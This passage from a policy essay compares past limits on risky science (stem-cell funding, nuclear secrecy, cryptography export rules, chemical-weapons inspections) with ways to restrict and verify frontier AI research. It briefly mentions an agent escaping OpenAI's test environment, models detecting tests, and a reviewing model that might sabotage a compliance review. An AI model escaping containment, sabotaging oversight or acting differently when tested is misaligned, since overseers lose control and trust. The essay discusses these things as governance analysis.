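As an invented example, suppose that US citations to the stem-cell articles doubled while foreign citations quadrupled, giving a ratio of 0.5. If the same ratio for RNA interference was 0.8, the effect would be 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so US output would be 37.5% lower than otherwise expected. The actual model also adjusts for each article's age and popularity.

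Furman and colleagues found a shortfall in US output of 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference between US output and output elsewhere was no longer statistically significant, though this doesn't prove a complete recovery. Uncertainty probably caused some of the early damage, because the shortfall began in the year the new administration froze grant proposals before announcing its policy. The May 2025 order left virologists in a similar position for over a year.

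Scientists with other sources of support mostly got around the limit. Output fell by about 33% at the top 25 US universities and by 46% at other US institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers by Americans with foreign partners fell only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

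Citations are only a rough measure of research, and counting citations to the 16 articles misses new work that doesn't build on them. The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cells with other stem cells, they found a clear US shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less because scientists who lost funding could easily switch to adult or animal cells, which would raise output in the comparison field. With either comparison, the limit delayed American work by a few years and did the most harm where scientists had no alternative to federal money.

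### Registering AI research plans

Of these tools, tiered review may transfer best to AI, provided it is fast. Scher proposes that organisations likely to do restricted research register their plans before they start. Hospitals and universities already do something similar for experiments on people. Their review boards are slow, but he thinks automation could make the process much faster. He expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also make violations harder to excuse, because if forbidden work took place, either the reviewers had wrongly approved it or the researchers had evaded registration, which would itself be a clear offence.

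Review speed matters more in AI than in biology because many AI experiments are short. A server with eight H100 chips could repeat the transformer paper's experiments in three and a half hours, so a two-week review would take 96 times as long as the work. A team could run 50 attempts of that size in about a week, but reviewing each one in turn would add almost two years, while a single two-week review could cover all 50. Reviewers should therefore approve a plan with limits on its method and scale, and require another review only if researchers exceed those limits.

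Automated screening could keep the number of human reviews manageable. If software flagged 585 of 10,000 plans, as in the earlier example of paper review, and an expert spent two hours on each, the reviews would take 1,170 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Error rates would probably be higher than in that example because a plan contains less information than a finished paper. Scher himself names the difficulty of predicting what research will lead to as a weakness of registration.

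AI systems may also produce far more research plans than people do. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to fall almost to zero, which would make testing the main constraint. A regulator could respond by requiring registration only when someone requests compute for an experiment. Untested ideas would then need no registration, but the rule would miss experiments run on unmonitored private chips.

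### Exemptions that can end

The biological cases also suggest how to exempt application-specific research. Under the 2014 pause, the NIH could exempt individual projects without rewriting the rule. An AI regulator could do the same, with a deadline for each decision so that a hospital doesn't wait a year to learn that its work is exempt. Allowing such appeals would be especially useful for the broad categories in the MIRI draft treaty, where the regulator could also use them to decide whether a project is controlled or banned.

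The 2026 policy usefully extends its definition to research that "achieves" a listed outcome, so a project can fall under the rule even if nobody intended that outcome. A similar AI rule could exempt a translation project at the start, then require its researchers to stop and report if their method unexpectedly made general-purpose models much more efficient. In 2017, such a rule would at most have given officials a chance to act after the transformer was discovered but before it was published, and only if the researchers had recognised how widely useful the design was.

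### Disclosure at conferences

Even without a new law, conferences can ask researchers to describe possible harms. NeurIPS required a statement on the broader impact of each paper in 2020 and replaced it a year later with a checklist that includes questions about harm. Disclosure takes little effort and may alert a reviewer to a danger that the researchers know best. But reviewers see it only after the experiment is over, and often after the paper is already online.

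Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), writing about military use of AI in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, think disclosure alone can be counterproductive because people may fill in a form instead of changing a decision. They want conferences to enforce conditions on how others use the research, and they want funders to attach binding safeguards to grants. They would let institutions block the transfer or deployment of results, but not the research itself or its publication. They support this with a simple mathematical model whose values they chose themselves, so it shows how a veto might work but not how well one has worked in practice.

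A conference also has power only over people who want to publish there. Leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and a stricter disclosure rule would give them one more reason to do so.

### Speeding up protective research

A government can speed up work that protects against dangerous research as well as slowing the research itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive. If a dangerous ability is four years away and the defence against it is six, people will be exposed for two years. Delaying the danger by one year and bringing the defence forward by one would close the gap without preventing either technology.

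Asilomar included an early version of this idea. Some experiments could not begin until microbiologists had bred a safer strain of bacteria, so people who wanted to run those experiments had a reason to help develop the strain. An AI regulator could likewise forbid certain experiments with autonomous agents until independent testers had shown that a containment system could hold the agents. The escape from OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026 suggests that such a system does not yet exist for the most capable agents.

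It is hard to decide which research is protective, because some safety work also improves models. Training on human feedback makes them both safer and more useful, and interpretability work has helped researchers design more efficient networks. Better containment or tests for dangerous behaviour seem safer choices, because they add less to what a model can do. No study comparable to those on select agents and stem cells has measured whether favouring protective AI research changes the order of discoveries.

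### Where the biological model does not fit

The largest difference is who funds the research. Most of the US restrictions on virus and stem-cell research worked by withholding federal grants, but companies fund much of the research on frontier AI. Academics produced only seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study of compute. Even if all seven had depended on federal grants, conditions on those grants would not have covered the other 29. The 2026 biology policy has a similar gap because, according to 虎嗅网, the US government needs a new law from Congress to control risky, privately funded research.

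Grant conditions could therefore burden the wrong people. In the stem-cell case, rich institutions found other funding while poorer ones fell behind. In AI, grant conditions would mainly restrict universities, which do much of the medical and safety research that a regulator wants to spare. Conditions on government contracts or data-centre permits would reach AI companies more directly.

AI researchers also don't need a special laboratory. A government can inspect the few buildings equipped for work on Ebola, but eight H100 GPUs fit in an ordinary server room. A sealed laboratory can contain a virus, and an isolated computer may be able to contain a model, but a researcher can still remember a training method and use it elsewhere.

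Voluntary pauses depend on a small group that agrees about the danger. In 2012, 39 researchers could speak for most of the laboratories doing the H5N1 experiments in question, whereas frontier AI research involves perhaps tens of thousands of people. AI researchers also have no agreed list of dangerous experiments like the one in the 1974 letter. An obvious first entry would be experiments in which a model trains its successor without human approval, since lawmakers and some researchers already want to ban them. But that entry would not cover the small efficiency experiments that gradually make a training threshold obsolete.

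## Keeping discoveries secret and reviewing publications

A moratorium is meant to prevent an experiment, whereas a secrecy rule lets researchers make the discovery and is meant to stop it from spreading, either by classifying it or by having officials review papers before publication. The discoverer can still use the result, so secrecy does little to slow the leading laboratory and at best stops others from catching up. The US government tried this first with nuclear physics and then with cryptography, and it worked much better for nuclear physics.

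### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists started nuclear secrecy themselves. In 1936 Szilard assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, Szilard worried in particular about how many neutrons each fission releases. A neutron can split another uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. If each fission causes *k* others on average, the number of fissions in round *n* is *k*^*n*. If *k* is less than 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, the eightieth round splits 2^80 atoms, or about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

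In February 1939 Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot, who was studying fission in Paris, to hold back any results on whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who were working on the same question in New York, asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing their own papers. Joliot's team refused. In March it reported that fission does release neutrons, and on 22 April it published an estimate of about 3.5 per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The New York physicists then let the journal print their papers. Within days of the April paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible uranium explosive, and officials in Berlin called a meeting of physicists. By the end of the year, physicists had published about 100 papers on fission.

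Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war began in Europe. That June, two Californian physicists published their discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British colleagues protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised a committee to review fission papers sent by American journals. When the committee withheld a paper, the journal recorded the date it had arrived and could print it with that date after the war. Authors therefore kept the credit for being first, which removed one of their main reasons to refuse.

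The most important withheld result was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi's group found that pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and found far too much absorption, probably because of impurities. Boron absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so one boron atom among 200,000 carbon atoms doubles the absorption.

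According to a history by Arvin Quist, quoted in Mark and Scher's study of US law on restricting AI, *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the Germans ignored graphite for the rest of the war and relied on heavy water, but never had enough of it for their key experiments. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American measurement. Other historians are less sure, because at least one German physicist suspected the impurities and army officials thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. In either case, withholding the measurement mattered only because it would have corrected the mistake Bothe made by using impure graphite.

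Stopping publication also gave outsiders a clue to the secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

### Information that is secret from the start

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how the Act continued the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, under a new civilian commission. The Act created a category called Restricted Data. Since Congress revised the Act in 1954, this has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy.

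Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as anyone produces it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The rule applies even to a professor working alone without government money. Under the statute, *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, information leaves the category only when the government determines that publishing it would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

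This avoids the need to describe a discovery in advance, because the law names a subject and covers whatever anyone later finds within it. But the subject has to be narrow. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to design a bomb, whereas an equivalent rule for methods that make AI more efficient would cover a large part of computer science.

Prosecutors have rarely used the Act against leaks. Mark and Scher explain that a public trial may force the government to reveal more than the defendant did. In 2008, prosecutors relied instead on espionage law to charge Ben-Ami Kadish with passing documents to Israel, including restricted data on nuclear weapons.

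### The Progressive case

The main court test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's writer, Howard Morland, was a freelancer without access to classified documents. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, officials offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data. The editor refused and said he was "incredulous" that someone with Morland's limited background could have found such an important secret so easily.

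To stop the article, the government had to ask a court for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the leading case, decided eight years earlier in 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, in an opinion that one other justice joined, wrote that a prior restraint required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

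*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) records that the court issued a temporary order against the magazine on 9 March. Later that month, Judge Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction, finding that the disputed passages violated the Atomic Energy Act and that the government had met Stewart's test. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes his view that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a mistaken ruling against the government might help to bring about thermonuclear annihilation.

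The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public, as The Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). In September a newspaper in Madison strengthened that argument by printing a letter that contained much of the same information, and the government gave up its case. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), dated 1 October, does little more than dismiss the appeal. The article appeared in November.

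The order delayed the article by about eight months. No higher court decided whether Warren was right or whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. His ruling shows that a judge can find that a case meets Stewart's test, but it does not bind other courts.

### Export control and published cryptography

US export law had treated encryption as a munition since the 1950s. This mattered little while governments did most of the research, but by the late 1970s academics were publishing public-key methods, unaware that Britain's GCHQ had already discovered them in secret. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned an engineering society that presenting such work at an international meeting might break the law. That summer *Scientific American* described the RSA method and invited readers to write to MIT for the technical report. MIT delayed the mailing while lawyers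 considered the warning, then sent out thousands of copies.

The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. *Restricted Research*, the annotated research article of the MIRI draft treaty, notes that officials have issued hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography. But they can issue one only when somebody applies for a patent. In 1978 they imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and withdrew it within months, after his university protested.

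In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended a compromise in which researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could ask for changes. Many researchers took part. Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on encryption software, and in 1989 the NSA objected to it. Someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

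Software spread just as easily. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters also published the program's code in a book, took it to Europe and scanned it.

Export control was more effective against commercial products. For years American companies generally had to limit software sold abroad to 40-bit keys, which have 2^40 (about a trillion) possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break one using spare time on about 120 computers. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many to try. Foreign customers therefore received weaker products even though the stronger methods were in any university library. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers found that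 attackers could still trick many websites into using keys of the old export strength.

### What the courts held in Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it, whether as a paper, as source code or as instructions in English. He sued in 1995. The rulings were much narrower than the claim, common in popular accounts, that he established that code is free speech and so ended the export controls.

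| Ruling | What the court held | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| District court, 1996 | Source code is speech, and the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint | The government moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department |
| District court, 1997 | The Commerce Department's rules were unlawful too | The government appealed, and the order did not take effect meanwhile |
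| Ninth Circuit panel, May 1999 | The licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint on scientific expression | The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 |
| Sixth Circuit, *Junger*, 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | Still binding in four states, but the court did not strike down the rules |
| District court, 2003 | Nothing on whether the current rules were constitutional | The court dismissed Bernstein's case |

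The opinion people usually have in mind is Judge Fletcher's (1999) in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She then applied three requirements the Supreme Court set in 1965 for licensing speech. Any restraint must last only a brief, specified time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case. The export rules failed all three. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

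Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow and wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She did not rule on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly. One of the three judges dissented because he thought most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in any idea it conveys.

The opinion lasted less than five months before Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew it and ordered a new hearing before a larger panel. There was no binding precedent because the appeals court withdrew its opinion, although Mark and Scher attribute the lack of precedent to the government withdrawing the case. The larger panel never ruled, because in January 2000 the Commerce Department changed the rules so that people could post encryption source code online if they notified the government. The case went back to the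 district court, where, according to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), a government lawyer said that officials did not want researchers to email them every time they changed an algorithm. The judge dismissed the case, relying on such assurances.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But he added that courts should still consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely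 conjectural". The court sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules.

The courts were only part of the reason for the change in 2000. American software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and by then anyone abroad could get strong encryption anyway.

### Classifying AI research under US law

Applying these cases to AI, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, discuss and teach them. It probably protects academic research most strongly and may protect commercial research less. A law classifying AI research would not restrain anybody until officials enforced it, but if they went to court to block a paper, they would be seeking the same kind of order as in the *Progressive* case.

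The government would then have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 gives government lawyers a real incident to cite, but their main problem is still showing what a particular paper would cause. A method that makes training 20% more efficient does no direct harm, and any disaster it contributed to would depend on what many other people did later.

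They consider it safer to license the release of models. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to discuss ideas, so the First Amendment may not cover them. Even if it does, courts accept licensing systems that have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and that require the government to justify any refusal. The government may also rely on less certain harms. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

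Licensing has legal risks too. Safety tests mostly examine the text a model produces, so a court might decide that the government is regulating the content of that text and apply its strictest standard. Mark and Scher think a carefully written law could survive even that standard. Scher's employer, MIRI, wants restrictions on research, which makes his doubts about classification more persuasive than those of someone who opposes restrictions.

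Either policy would need a new law, because no US agency has clear authority over AI research or model releases. It would also need exemptions from normal procedure. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 60 and review of the final rule 90 more, for a total of 240 days, not including drafting. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given score halves in about that time.

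Review before publication would face the same obstacles. Scher suggests that organisations doing controlled research submit their results to inspectors before publishing, with automated classifiers to speed up the checks. Researchers in sensitive areas would have to stop working in public code repositories, where others can see each change immediately. In the United States, such a system would probably need the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. If reviewers flagged 585 of 10,000 papers, as in the earlier example, and the researchers refused to withdraw them, the government might have to prove its case in court 585 times. A treaty would not remove this burden, because the Constitution limits what the US government can agree to enforce.

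But companies are free to keep their own methods secret, and the First Amendment does not stop them from requiring their staff to do the same. A government would avoid most of these problems by persuading the leading companies to publish less, but it would have no power over academics who wanted to publish.

### Why nuclear secrets were easier to keep

A censor has to recognise that a finding is sensitive before stopping its publication. In nuclear weapons work this is often easy, as with the shape of an implosion device. The importance of the graphite measurement was less obvious, but Szilard saw it because he knew what a reactor needed. The importance of an AI method often becomes clear only when it is used at scale, and by then many colleagues know about it.

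Secrecy also works better when others cannot find a substitute. A bomb designer who lacks a nuclear measurement has to make it again, which may take rare materials. AI developers can often reach a similar result another way. OpenAI's technique for learning from human feedback, for example, was complicated to run and used a separate model to score answers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published a simpler method that needed no such model and did about as well in their tests. After that, hiding the details of the older technique would have achieved little. A few advances may be harder to replace, and the transformer was probably one of them in 2017.

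The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is in the facilities needed to use the knowledge. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. Even so, few countries have nuclear weapons, which suggests that the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium has protected the world more than secrecy about designs. Mark and Scher say that any success of the born-secret rule may be indirect.

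The need for large data centres limits who can build frontier models, much as the difficulty of producing plutonium limits who can build nuclear bombs. It is a weaker barrier because, while a leaked bomb design does not make plutonium easier to produce, a leaked training method can reduce the number of chips required.

### How laboratory secrets spread

Many AI secrets are small enough to remember. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training data, for example, fits in a sentence. A company can watch for someone copying the many gigabytes of a large model, but that won't stop an employee from leaving with such a rule in memory. Scher describes this as a difficulty for any attempt to stop algorithms from spreading. He also doubts that company security would withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

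Staff also take what they know to new employers. California, where many leading companies are based, does not enforce contracts that bar people from working for a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing staff to take documents or reveal confidential methods, but a company can rarely prove that a former employee chose one experiment over another because of something learned in the old job. By 2023 all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google, though one of them, Shazeer, later returned.

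The number of people who know a secret makes a large difference. If *n* people know it and each has an independent chance *q* of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it survives *t* years is

(1 − *q*)^(*n* × *t*)

If 500 people know a secret and each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in any year, it has a 61% chance of surviving one year and an 8% chance of surviving five. With 20 people, it has a 90% chance of surviving five years. Real leaks are not independent, since one unhappy team may leave together, but the calculation shows why the Manhattan Project divided its work so that few people knew all of it. Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy, later complained that this division slowed the project.

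Competitors can also rediscover a method once they know it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept most of the training method secret, but competitors could see from the product what to look for. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

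Scher estimates that if the leading companies kept their methods secret, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. He expects secrecy to delay forbidden projects at first but to give no lasting assurance against them. The lag is only a rough measure of how fast secrets spread, because outsiders may also be behind because they lack chips, or may catch up through distillation.

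### The cost to later invention

The economist Daniel Gross measured the harm that secrecy does in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 patent applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It stopped processing them and forbade the inventors to disclose their work or apply for patents abroad. It cancelled nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could follow what happened to the inventions afterwards.

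He found that secrecy reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones and made it harder to turn them into products. The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view. These results have the same cause, since an order that hides an invention from an enemy also hides it from most of the people who might improve it.

The comparison is imperfect because officials chose inventions of military value, which may have developed differently from others even without secrecy. Patent data also leave out unpatented improvements. Most of the orders lasted only a few years, so the study provides little evidence about permanent secrecy, which might do more harm.

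A government that wants to slow AI would adopt the rule partly to reduce follow-on inventions. But a company that kept an efficient training method secret could still build larger models with it, while hospitals and academic safety researchers would have to work without it. Outside researchers would also find it harder to check how the most capable models work, because they would not know how the company trained them.

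## Detecting and deterring forbidden research

People can break a research ban or a secrecy rule without anyone noticing. Governments that agree on a ban therefore need verification, meaning methods that give one party justified confidence that another is following a rule. They also need penalties that deter most researchers from doing the banned work.

Scher's enforcement paper of June 2026 covers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with hidden data centres and professional security. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might do forbidden research while otherwise obeying the law. A rogue academic with little money might continue such research out of conviction. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms in four groups: eight aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations that declare risky but legal work, five at declared chips, and three at stopping the spread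 of dangerous models and methods.

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Scher and colleagues rank whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects. An engineer on the project can tell inspectors what a building is for, which a satellite photograph may not show. Anonymous channels reduce the risk of speaking up, and money can reward people who do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report violations 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project pays no penalties, so a treaty would need another source of money for rewards. Scher and colleagues also warn that such rewards may look like paying citizens to betray their country.

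Their draft treaty relies more on protecting whistleblowers. It cancels contract terms that forbid employees to report violations, and it obliges members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection. It also forbids retaliation, but asylum probably matters more, because the government bound by this rule may be the one the whistleblower exposed. A 1992 US law set a precedent by offering up to 750 visas to weapons scientists and other specialists from former Soviet states.

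Intelligence agencies can look for the same projects from outside by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and tracing payments for chips or new staff. Scher thinks AI research is harder to find this way than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few of them. An academic who continues forbidden research out of conviction may be easier to catch, since they may well publish the results. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

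Intelligence agencies can also report secret programs that don't exist. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US and British agencies believed that the country was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards. A false alarm about a secret AI project could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a determined state can keep a large project hidden. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons but has no inspectors. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague as weapons. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk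 in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. But they learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

If Biopreparat had 30,000 staff for the 15 years before Pasechnik left, it had one important defector in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have one about every 900 years. At the rate in the earlier example of company secrets, one disclosure per thousand people a year, the project would have a disclosure every two years. The Soviet rate is probably too low for most countries today, because many Biopreparat staff did not know the real purpose of their work and few could travel. Still, the gap suggests that the usefulness of whistleblowers depends heavily on where the project is.

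### Reading a company's code

A known company is the easiest violator to watch because it has an address and a lawful business to lose, since the treaty would let it keep selling access to its existing models. Article IX, on verifying the research rules, allows for auditors inside high-risk organisations, much like the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors can question staff and read records, but a few of them can't read everything that hundreds of engineers and their AI systems write.

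Scher therefore prefers automated code review. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only what matters for compliance, such as a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would investigate only when the system flagged a possible violation, so most trade secrets would stay inside the company.

The simplest way to defeat this review is to keep the forbidden code on a computer that the system never reads. Inspectors would need some assurance that the review covers every relevant file, which Scher names as one of the main difficulties. Staff might also disguise their code to fool the reviewing model, or the model might sabotage the review.

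Outside testers could look for signs of violations that the review had missed. If research and compute are both restricted, a company's models should not improve much, so an unexplained gain would suggest a violation. But models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and nobody can accurately predict how much ability a given amount of compute and data should produce. A surprising score would therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

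### Reviewing training runs and containing models

A group that finds a better method in secret will eventually want to train a large model with it, and the largest clusters would be in monitored buildings. Scher thinks inspectors should review the code for training runs there. Under the treaty, they would check that training runs too small to be banned but large enough to be monitored use only approved methods, such as those on a published list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research even if the researchers had worked in another building or country.

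Reviewing training runs is unusually useful because inspectors can catch the result of forbidden research without finding the people who did it. Review fails if the violators also train in secret. It may also miss an improvement in the training data, because methods for proving which data went into a model are not yet ready for use. If review relies on a list of approved methods, honest developers would have to wait for approval before using a harmless new one.

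Developers and governments will also worry about showing their code to a rival's inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which countries build a data centre, all verify it, and use it to run privacy-preserving computations. In principle, inspectors could then learn whether a training run broke the rules without seeing its details. Data-centre owners would first have to install special verification hardware, which nobody has built yet.

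The remaining group covers the spread of capable models. Once a model can do AI research, a violator no longer has to recruit scientists. Scher suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. Inspectors would check the data and run the tests. The tests could show that a model has a forbidden ability but could not prove that it lacks one, because testers may have failed to bring it out.

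Such limits would not affect models that companies have already trained, many of which write code well. The remaining defence for those models is to guard their weights. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He also considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, so a government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival.

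### Data centres that nobody has declared

Most of these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, because violators could use them to run both experiments and models that do the research.

A modest site would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's computing limits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher (2025) compares the power use of one H100 to that of an average home. A site with 1,000 H100s would therefore use as much power as a large village, which a factory or military base might hide. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second. It would reach 10^22 operations, where the treaty would begin monitoring, in seven hours, and 10^24, where the ban would apply, in 29 days.

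In the talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He worried that the United States and China might each set some chips aside before inspectors arrived and assign a few top scientists to a secret project. A longer delay between announcing a treaty and enforcing it would make this easier. Barnett also mentions smuggled chips, which may not appear in any formal records, and chips in military data centres that governments refuse to open. He thinks satellite images, electricity infrastructure and supply-chain paperwork could settle some of these doubts without a full inspection.

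Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be. The mechanisms look strong against a known company that wants to stay in business, but much weaker against a state. If they failed independently, three checks that each had a 30% chance of exposing a project would together have a 66% chance. But a state that hides its people and chips can defeat several checks at once, so adding more helps less than this calculation implies.

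### Challenge inspections

A treaty can give countries the right to demand an inspection of a suspected hidden site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. According to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, any member may request a "challenge inspection" of any facility or location in another member's territory. It can also ask the Convention's Executive Council for clarification and, if that doesn't settle the matter within 60 days, request a special session of all the members. The accused country cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours, but no government has ever requested one.

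Governments have often accused others of violating the Convention. In the Convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) examines why the United States did not use the inspection procedure instead. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, to identify those responsible as the next step.

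Syria also shows how much routine inspections can miss. The government declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. The OPCW plans to visit them all now that the government that hid them has fallen. OPCW (2026) describes a January visit to a military base with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons.

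Governments may hesitate to request an inspection because the request could expose their sources, and because finding nothing would seem to clear the accused. Both problems would be worse for AI research. A chemical plant can leave traces in its pipes and soil, but staff at an AI lab can erase a disk in minutes. The draft treaty would give a country 24 hours to admit inspectors and would let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time. Those searches could stop someone from removing the chips, but staff could still delete the research before inspectors entered.

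The treaty's two versions also differ on how much Executive Council support an inspection needs. *Article X* of the version for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a majority. Scher and colleagues' version requires consensus, which would let a council member block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure favours the accuser much more than either version, yet no government has used it.

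An international agency may be a better inspector than a rival government. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. Institutional bodies ran 21% of the mechanisms overall, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. This suggests that negotiators want an independent body for hostile cases. But the study counts mechanisms, so it can't show whether such a body makes governments more willing to request an inspection.

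### Penalties and incentives

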